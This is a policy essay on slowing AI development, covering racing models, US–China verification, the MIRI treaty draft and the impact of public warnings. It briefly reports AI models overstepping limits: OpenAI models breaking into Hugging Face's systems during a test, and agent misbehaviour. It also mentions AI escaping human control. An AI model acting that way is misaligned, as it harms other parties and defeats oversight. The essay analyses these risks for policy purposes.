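Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put less weight on the speed of research. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations, which change slowly. They want to reform institutions, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Resilience would include hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack and health services that can contain an engineered virus.

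They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this ends in superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Some academics are more dismissive. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech quoted in Scientific American, calls the companies' talk of recursive self-improvement a "hype train".

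If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, a delay of a few months in AI capabilities matters less, since hospitals and governments will take years to absorb the existing models. But this applies better to the wider economy than to AI companies. Anthropic, at least, has changed very quickly, with Claude taking on a fast-growing role in its research. Resilience would limit the damage from a cyberattack or an epidemic, but it would help much less against an AI system that had escaped human control and could adapt to whatever defences people built.

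Resilience doesn't require anyone to slow down, which makes it easier to agree on. The same is true of the proposal in *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) that the government avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate competently, in case that becomes necessary. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, likewise looks for policies that governments would have little reason to regret. But if dangerous AI is only a year or two away, a government that waits for clear evidence may not have time to use its new abilities.

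The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, would deal with this by deciding on the response in advance. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research could pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed one, incentives would shift their resources towards spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. Until then, nobody would have to slow down. But it is hard to tell when a company has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's inconclusive tests for biological dangers showed.

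## Could rival companies and countries slow down together?

The usual objection to a slowdown is that rivals will overtake whoever slows first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which AI may be safer if everyone slows down but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, so both would break a promise to slow down. But if an AI catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough, a side may do better by holding back as long as its rival does too.

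### Two companies and a shared disaster

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two companies that care only about their own profits would hold back without a government forcing them to. Each company can see the other's capability and can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the leading company's capability is above the safety level, and it would permanently end both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.

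In the simplest case, the hazard rate λ is the same however far capabilities run ahead of safety. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. If both stay level with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no danger. Racing together therefore brings (1 − g)(α − β) of extra growth at the price of λ. A company whose rival races regardless would lose more by slowing, because it would give up (1 − g)α of growth. These two amounts are the boundaries between three outcomes. Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and g is one half:

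| Hazard rate once capabilities are ahead of safety | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both companies race |
| 5% to 10% a year | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 10% a year | Both companies pace |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off if both kept to the safe speed. Each sticks to that speed because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't. But a company that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead, so in this range the objection holds only when one company slows down alone.

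Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because companies give up less growth by not letting AI development get ahead of it. If g rises to three quarters, the boundaries fall to 2.5 and 5 percent.

The result is less comforting when AI is very profitable. Suppose a year at full speed multiplies a company's profit by seven, and a rival's year at full speed cuts it by nearly two-thirds (α = 2 and β = 1). If g is one half, racing remains stable up to a hazard rate of 1 a year, so companies that count only their profits would accept up to a 63 percent chance of disaster within the year.

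Whether the leader pauses also depends on how far capabilities are ahead of safety at the start. If the gap is large, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. If the gap is small, the leader may pause, but its rival catches up in the meantime, so a company that pauses has to be willing to give up its lead.

### Hidden progress

Companies use their strongest AI systems internally before releasing them, so rivals see each other's progress late. In an extended version of the model, a company learns of its rival's progress only after a delay L. A company that secretly races for that long builds a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival then starts racing. In the middle range, restraint holds only if L is short enough.

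Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of about a year with the growth rates in the table, a discount rate of 15 percent and a hazard rate of 5.5 percent a year. Raising the hazard rate to 8 percent lengthens the delay to about eight years, because a secret race is then more dangerous for the company that starts it. If everything happened ten times as fast, the one-year delay would shrink to about five weeks.

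Evaluators embedded in companies could shorten the delay by reporting what the companies have built before they release it. This would work only if the information reached rivals or a regulator who would act on it. An evaluator who checks safety practices and keeps everything else confidential would not deter a secret race.

The model leaves out several things that matter in practice. In the model, companies can't speed up safety by spending more on it, and the danger depends only on how far capabilities are ahead of safety, so a reckless advance is no riskier than a careful one. There are also only two companies, and neither learns from the other's discoveries. More companies would probably make restraint harder, as they do in most cases in *Racing to the Precipice*.

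### One company's restraint and a common rule

In Gan's model of three racing companies, a company is much less willing to delay alone than under a common rule for all three. Under the common rule, a month's delay is acceptable if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, which makes up for getting the profits a month later. A company acting alone needs a reduction of about 0.083, or 33 times as much, mainly because the delay makes it less likely to win market leadership.

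In the model, if one of the three companies almost stops capability research, the other two cut the share of computing power they spend on it only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three almost stop, the risk falls to about 6 percent, or to 4.1 percent if they also raise safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 percent. One company's restraint therefore reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as the same restraint by all three.

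The most prominent voluntary agreement so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't limit the speed of AI development. The chip designer Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed it in September 2026. They committed to internal safety controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee, but the accord has no penalties. In Gan's model, companies would respond to safer AI by doing more capability research. If the accord led each company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, they would raise the share spent on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk would fall only to about 54 percent.

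That prediction is probably too pessimistic, because the model leaves out the revenue that real companies need from customers before the race ends, so its companies lose nothing by taking chips away from those customers. But audits alone seem unlikely to make anyone slow down.

Gan finds one alternative to a common rule, which is for every company to publish its capability discoveries immediately. No company could then get ahead, so each would slow to the pace that suits them all. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some discoveries secret, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published.

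### Competition law

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. American courts almost automatically treat agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as unlawful, and a joint promise to develop new models more slowly might look like a limit on output. The law is more lenient towards joint research and technical standard-setting. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying projects by a "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. Even the accord may raise problems, because its signatories promise to meet regularly to set safety standards.

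The legal suspicion is reasonable, because the common rule in Gan's model is the one that earns the companies the most money in total, which is also what a cartel aims for. Gan thinks the law can distinguish standards for safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices, but the model doesn't include prices, so it can't show that customers would be better off.

Companies can do much without agreeing on speed. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Antitrust law also mainly targets agreements, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model each company restrains itself independently. But such restraint is fragile when companies can't see what their rivals are doing, and sharing that information might itself look like collusion. A government could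 avoid this problem by setting the same limit for every company, since the companies would not need to agree with each other.

### When would a state choose to pause?

A domestic law does not bind foreign competitors, so the same objection applies to countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each decide once whether to race to superintelligence or pause. In the model, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and a state that pauses and wins has no such risk.

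In the harshest version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states. Suppose the states are evenly matched. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. With the paper's formulas and its low setting for technological uncertainty, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance of winning to 82 percent, so racing is worth

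0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 if C is above about 1.6. A state whose rival is racing is much harder to restrain. If it pauses, the rival wins 82 percent of the time, so the risk of catastrophe falls only from 15 to about 12 percent. Pausing alone therefore makes sense only if C is above about 8.9.

These numbers are easier to judge as a measure of how bad a government thinks losing the race would be compared with a catastrophe. A government that considers losing more than about 39 percent as bad will race. One that considers it less than about 10 percent as bad will pause whatever its rival does. Between those thresholds, each government will pause if it trusts the other to pause, as Fudenberg and Koh found for companies. Governments should become willing to pause sooner than companies do, because they have reason to count their citizens' lives, while the companies in that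 model count only profits.

A clear lead also changes the result. Suppose one state would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice. Both then pause once C is above about 3.6, because the leader does better by pausing even if the other state races, and the other state gains too little by racing alone. But if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it. Opponents of a slowdown fear this outcome, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion.

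They argue that governments' concern about losing control has been growing since 2023, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. The model can't be used to estimate how close, because nobody has measured C for any government. It also makes pausing look too attractive in one respect, because it assumes that two states that pause still end up with a safe winner. That describes a careful race better than a ban under which nobody builds superintelligence. The model also has each state decide only once, so neither can respond when the other cheats.

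### How far behind is China?

How long one country could slow down without being overtaken depends on its lead. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for models whose weights anyone can download, by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

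Other estimates are a little longer. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap between open and closed models at about four months, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese gap may grow to as much as nine months. All these estimates compare released models. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true lead could be longer. A Chinese company could also have a better model than the ones it gives away.

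The gap in computing power is much wider. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Chinese centre will grow to the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia this year.

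China's models can be so close to the leading ones, despite its having much less hardware, partly because catching up is easier than leading. Developers can study published research and train their models on the outputs of better ones. So a follower that depends on the leader's discoveries will also slow down when those discoveries stop.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how a follower catches up with a leader. Each month the follower advances through its own research and also closes about a tenth of the remaining gap by learning from the leader, so it learns less as the gap shrinks. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's forecasts and fitted the rest of the model to match, so the example illustrates the effect but isn't evidence of its size. The general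 point is still sound, and a three-month lead doesn't mean that China would catch up after a three-month pause.

An American slowdown could still increase the danger worldwide if China kept racing. In Gan's example, two of the AI Futures Project's rules have this effect: the monthly risk cap and the lag on models used for research. Both slow American companies mostly late in the race, when catching up would give China very capable AI. Minimum shares for customers and safety research partly avoid this problem because they spread the delay more evenly.

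### A draft treaty

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed plan for stopping the race, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under the plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition and bring in as many other countries as possible.

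The agreement would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Governments would also track down existing chips and follow new ones from the factory. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which were worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be kept at a monitored site.

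Limits on chips would not be enough, because better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power. The MIRI researchers cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, too few for anyone to be monitoring it. The draft therefore also bans research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement impossible to verify, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars.

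If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the work by other means. That may be enough against a small country, but against the United States or China the most credible threat is that the other will start racing again.

The MIRI researchers admit that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They hoped governments would build up to it, starting with measures for openness and mutual confidence. They also thought the plan would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that waiting would make it harder. For example, once AI can do much of AI research, governments have to control what people do with existing models as well as the training of new ones. The world is much closer to that point now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development.

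### Checking chips and algorithms

Chips are easier to monitor than ideas, but they are still hard to count when their owners hide them. Cottier and Bye estimated the computing capacity of a Chinese data centre from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, without help from Huawei. Their 90 percent range was 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so outsiders can find a huge site without being able to measure its capacity precisely.

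Smuggled chips are even harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The gap is as large as 16 data centres like Huawei's. Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the country's total at 2.7 and 2.8 million. One is based on adding up supplies and the other on guesses about demand, so the close match may be luck. Inspectors with sales records and access to buildings would make better estimates than these outsiders, but they would start with many chips unaccounted for.

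Research on algorithms leaves much less evidence. A researcher can test an idea in small experiments that look like permitted work, then save it until the agreement ends or breaks down. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence services and a list of approved training methods. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, which helps. But interviews will reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know what a project has discovered.

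Thorough checks can also deter the countries that most need them. Gan cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to expose cheating can also threaten the inspected country's security. In AI, an inspector confirming that a company isn't training a forbidden model might also learn how it trains its permitted ones.

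### Why an agreement gets weaker with time

A pause becomes less safe over time, even if everyone complies fully, because computing power keeps growing. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan supposes that the United States and China both stop advancing AI capabilities while their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A secret Chinese programme would need 12 months to reach the American level if it began at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it began two years later.

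That gives inspectors less time. If they have a 20 percent chance of finding a secret programme each month, they have a 93 percent chance of finding it within 12 months, but only about a 72 percent chance within 5.7 months. To keep the chance at 93 percent, they would have to inspect about twice as intensively, and at some point the burden of inspections on a country would outweigh what it gains from the agreement.

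In Gan's example that point comes when a secret programme needs less than 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause:

| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain by keeping it |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both also do a verified amount of safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |

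The exact months depend on what Gan assumes each country would gain and lose, and no government has published such figures. The table is more useful for showing how much depends on cheap monitoring. All the periods are shorter than the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*. That plan controls the supply of new chips, which should help a great deal, since growing computing power shortens the time available to catch cheats.

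A closer race makes an agreement harder. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up, which is too short in the basic example. America's large advantage in chips therefore makes a deal with China easier to enforce, but also makes America less eager to sign one.

### When restraint is credible

Rivals can credibly agree to slow down if both think a catastrophe would be much worse than losing the race, and if each can detect cheating and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. American companies could be the first to meet the second condition. One government can set the same limit for all of them, place evaluators inside each company and punish violations, so the companies don't have to trust one another.

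Foreign competition limits how long such a rule can last, but even a short one may be worthwhile. In Gan's three-company model, the best common rule that delays AI by no more than 12 months lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. This assumes that safety research is as productive as Gan supposes and leaves out any danger from a foreign rival.

The most credible agreement between the United States and China would be narrow or fairly short, with limits on new chips and regular renewal dates. Amodei likewise expects countries to agree much more easily on a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, than on a speed limit for self-improving AI. The decades-long halt that the MIRI researchers want would also have to keep both countries from secretly improving their algorithms, and nobody has yet shown how inspectors could check that.

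## Have warnings by prominent people changed where the effort goes?

The researchers who drafted the strictest treaty on superintelligence admit that governments lack the political will to sign it. Public warnings are one way to build that will, and scientists, executives and celebrities have issued them repeatedly since 2014. The warnings brought money into safety research and probably helped persuade governments to set up safety institutes. There is much less evidence that they changed the share of effort that goes to safety or slowed capability research.

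A warning may lead a donor to pay for safety research, or a student to choose safety over another field. When famous scientists express a worry, others can study it with less fear of looking foolish. Warnings may also prompt voters to press governments to act, and company leaders to change their policies, out of conviction or to avoid regulation.

But a change that follows a warning may have other causes. AI became far more capable over these years, budgets grew, and accidents alarmed people who had never read an open letter. The best evidence is usually a decision-maker's own account of why they acted, preferably one given at the time.

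### Hawking, Musk and Gates

A few months after Hawking and his three co-authors published their article in May 2014, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, said he agreed with Musk and didn't understand why some people weren't concerned.

That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a new non-profit that Tegmark had helped found, held an AI conference in Puerto Rico. It also published an open letter in which many leading AI researchers called for work on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but didn't ask anyone to slow down. Days later Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research. In the announcement, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Robohub, 2015), he said he agreed with the researchers who had called AI safety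 important.

Musk made the gift right after attending the conference and cited the researchers' letter as a reason, so the evidence of cause and effect is better here than for any later warning. He might have given the money anyway, since he already advised CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risks. CSER (2015) reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI, and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics.

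Nearly 300 teams applied for the first grants. Open Philanthropy thought the planned 6 million dollars would not cover all the proposals worth funding, so it added 1.186 million. According to *Elon Musk Donates Millions to Protect Humans from Artificial Intelligence* (Crowe, 2015), 37 teams received about 7 million dollars over three years, or roughly 190,000 each. Open Philanthropy described this as the field's first formal call for proposals and the first set of grants meant explicitly for mainstream academics. Russell and Christiano both led projects.

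Some of the projects would probably have found funding elsewhere, so not all of the money went to extra research. FLI had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy suspected that this drove away some strong proposals from leading institutions, and that it partly explained why the winners did so little work on deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models. The grants helped start an academic field but hardly changed the balance of research. By 2019, only 9 of about 3,000 papers at the main machine learning conferences were on safety.

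### The two statements of 2023

In March 2023 FLI published a second open letter, which asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first thousand or so people to sign. A year later Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that it had more than 30,000 signatures. He admitted that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

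Sam Altman criticised the letter for lacking technical detail about where to pause. Two months later he signed a much shorter statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) gives its full text, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, and Amodei also signed the statement, which did not commit its signatories to changing anything.

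The pause letter did better at its second aim, which was to make it safe for people in the field to voice fears about AI. Tegmark said in an interview that this was mainly what he wanted, because many researchers and executives had been anxious about AI but afraid of ridicule (reported in AIPressRoom's *Six months on from the "pause" letter*). Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) concluded that the letter had helped to make such fears normal to express. The investor Reid Hoffman told Axios that the people who wrote the letter had lost credibility with AI developers. If so, the damage was limited, because several leading developers signed the extinction statement soon afterwards.

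Governments did a great deal in the following year:

- The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies.
- President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.
- Britain held the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration.
- Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes.
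- The European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act.

The warnings deserve more credit for some of these than for others. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so the pause letter can't have started it. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months before the letter, would have pushed governments to act anyway. The case for an effect is stronger in Britain, because the Bletchley summit was specifically about frontier AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how people assess extreme risks, notes that the question of existential risk had reached both the White House and 10 Downing Street before the summit. But only a month after the letter, Britain announced 100 million pounds for the team that became its safety institute, and governments rarely plan spending on that scale so quickly. The warnings probably influenced what the institute works on more than the decision to fund it.

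The institutes are the most concrete result. But government bodies employ only about an eighth of the people in the 2025 headcount, so government hiring explains little of the field's size, even if the warnings caused all of it. Government support can also disappear. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names that year.

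Aguirre had called the White House commitments "not nearly up to the task". In September 2023 he told Axios that the British summit was the best hope of slowing AI down. He also pointed out that China already required chatbots to get official approval before release, which he took as proof that governments can slow AI releases if they want to.

### A ban on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 more than 700 people called for an end to the development of superintelligence, as AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported. FLI again organised the statement, which asks for a ban until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center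 for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and put the number of signatures at over 50,000.

None of the signatories FLI highlighted ran a leading AI company, and the companies kept training stronger models. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI. The statement may have made that easier to propose, especially since it had supporters in both parties, but there is no direct evidence that it influenced him.

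In a poll FLI published at the same time, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports Tegmark's stronger claim that 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have got this figure by subtracting the 5 percent who support the current unregulated development. But the remaining 95 percent could include people who want regulation and also want their country to win the race, as well as people with no opinion.

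### The employees' letter

The people who signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" were building frontier models. The letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out on 28 July 2026, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter.

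Zvi reproduces a count of signatures from the first evening, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn. By then, 546 people at Anthropic had signed (9.8 percent of staff), as had 350 at OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 at Google DeepMind (1.9 percent). Overall, about 4 percent of the three companies' staff had signed. Many of the others sell products or may never have seen the letter, so the low share doesn't mean that they opposed it, and we can't tell from the letter what a typical employee thinks. Senior researchers were much more likely to sign.

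Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, had already suggested preparing the tools for a slowdown. He told Analytics India Magazine in 2023 that companies would never pause voluntarily and that somebody should build a "pause button". Soares thought the new letter understated the danger, and compared its tone to engineers calling a bridge promising but uncertain when they think it may well collapse. Zvi answered that the softer wording brought in people who would not have signed anything stronger.

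Four days earlier, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, had published a letter defending models whose weights anyone can download. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI later signed this letter too. A company can consistently support both letters, but releasing weights makes the other letter harder to act on, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

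In the same month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. This may explain the employees' alarm better than any earlier warning does. They could also see AI taking over more of their own work.

By November the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline is useful for building trust, but it can't be used to verify that anyone has slowed down. There is no evidence that the employees' letter led to the hotline.

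### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his call for pacing AI development at ten in the morning on 12 September 2026, shortly after an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about AI's threat to humanity. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, whose company had been absent from earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" within an hour. Altman agreed at half past twelve that companies needed to pace frontier development, and Hassabis endorsed the general direction that evening but said the details needed work.

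Earlier warnings had not persuaded Amodei to ask for this. Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei still considers the 2023 pause letter premature. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the speed of recent progress and the misbehaviour of OpenAI's agents. But earlier warnings may have made it easier for him to speak, since a chief executive could hardly have made such a call in 2014 without seeming eccentric.

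Until then, company leaders had mostly supported statements that asked little of their own companies:

| Warning | Request | Support from AI company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Research letter, January 2015 | More research on robust and beneficial AI | DeepMind's founders |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months | Musk, who was starting a rival company |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis |
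| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban until it is safe and the public supports it | None of the leading companies' heads |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Develop the tools for a slowdown | Amodei, with official endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Slower growth in capabilities | Altman, Hassabis and Musk |

The September endorsements break this pattern, although agreeing in a short post that companies should slow down is much easier than agreeing on how much. They also led to some action, as Anthropic let in outside evaluators and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. He also told *Fortune* that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. But the White House accord that most of the companies signed that month does not limit their speed.

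### What the public and the White House want

In a poll of 2,140 American adults in late September, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast, and gives a margin of error of about 3 points for the whole sample. About 8 in 10 people considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half gave competition with China that much importance.

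The interviews took place about two weeks after the company leaders' endorsements, but one poll can't show whether the endorsements changed anyone's mind. People also have worries of their own. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

President Trump resisted a slowdown from the start, mainly because he feared China would gain an advantage. On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On 4 October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told Reuters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful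 management and that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

So he softened his tone but still opposed strong regulation. The midterm elections in early November may have influenced him as much as the warnings did. In the September poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Berkowitz describes members of Congress begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI before the elections.

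His administration had already done more to restrict frontier models than any open letter had. In the summer Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and Nolan reports that officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These measures came before the September warnings, and they kept customers from using finished models rather than stopping companies' work on the next ones.

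### Do warnings attract builders?

Telling people that a technology could transform or destroy the world may make some of them want to build it first. OpenAI is the strongest example. In February 2015 Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and praised Bostrom's book. In an email to Musk that May, which became public through a lawsuit, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google got there first. They launched OpenAI that December.

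OpenAI's founders and backers pledged a billion dollars, but the company later said it had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Even so, Musk probably put more money into OpenAI than into the grants for safety research, and worry about AI helped motivate both. OpenAI did safety research, but it also later released ChatGPT and started the present commercial race.

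*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the related claim that talk of extinction creates hype and investment. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted investors and the rapid progress that followed made people worry. That is probably right about the boom after 2022. But if the early warnings helped to create OpenAI, they also had some part in creating ChatGPT, so the two explanations partly overlap.

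We can't tell how much sooner frontier AI arrived because of this. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so someone would probably have built a similar product without OpenAI. Amodei's history is also mixed. He says he joined the field in 2014 because he hoped AI would speed up medical research, and only then came to understand the risks. In 2015 he helped Open Philanthropy review applications for the safety grants. He later left OpenAI to found Anthropic with colleagues who wanted a more careful company. Hendrycks complained in 2023 that within two years Anthropic was doing the same thing as OpenAI.

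The early warnings therefore seem to have increased both kinds of research. They may well have increased capability research more.

### Do the warners profit?

David Sacks, an investor and former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their call for a slowdown was either an election stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Anthropic has since delayed a training run and begun waiting 14 days before using new models for research. Both measures are small, but they count in Anthropic's favour by Sacks's test.

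Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the law to require of others. He adds that bank supervisors are effective because the government imposes them, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators. Amodei's November proposals would address part of this criticism by making evaluators compulsory. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain why Amodei wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

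The suspicion of commercial motives is more convincing for Musk in 2023. He registered his AI company, xAI, in the same month he signed the pause letter, and a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given a newcomer time to catch up. But commercial motives can't explain why Hawking, Bengio or Prince Harry issued warnings. A company that stands to gain from a warning can still be right about the danger. Its interest is a better reason to distrust the rules it proposes than the warning itself, because the rules determine who gains.

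The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that three years after the pause letter, humans are still around and American unemployment is only 4.3 percent. This is a fair reply to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but it is little evidence against a risk of a few percent a year, because the world would probably survive three years of that. Bostrom feared that a failed call for a pause would discredit the people who made it. Some commentators do hold the 2023 letter against later calls, but the heads of the leading companies still called for slower progress in 2026.

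### Do warnings distract from present harms?

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday while AI was already causing harm. A British House of Lords committee later took a similar view, though it accepted that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about catastrophic risks from AI, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

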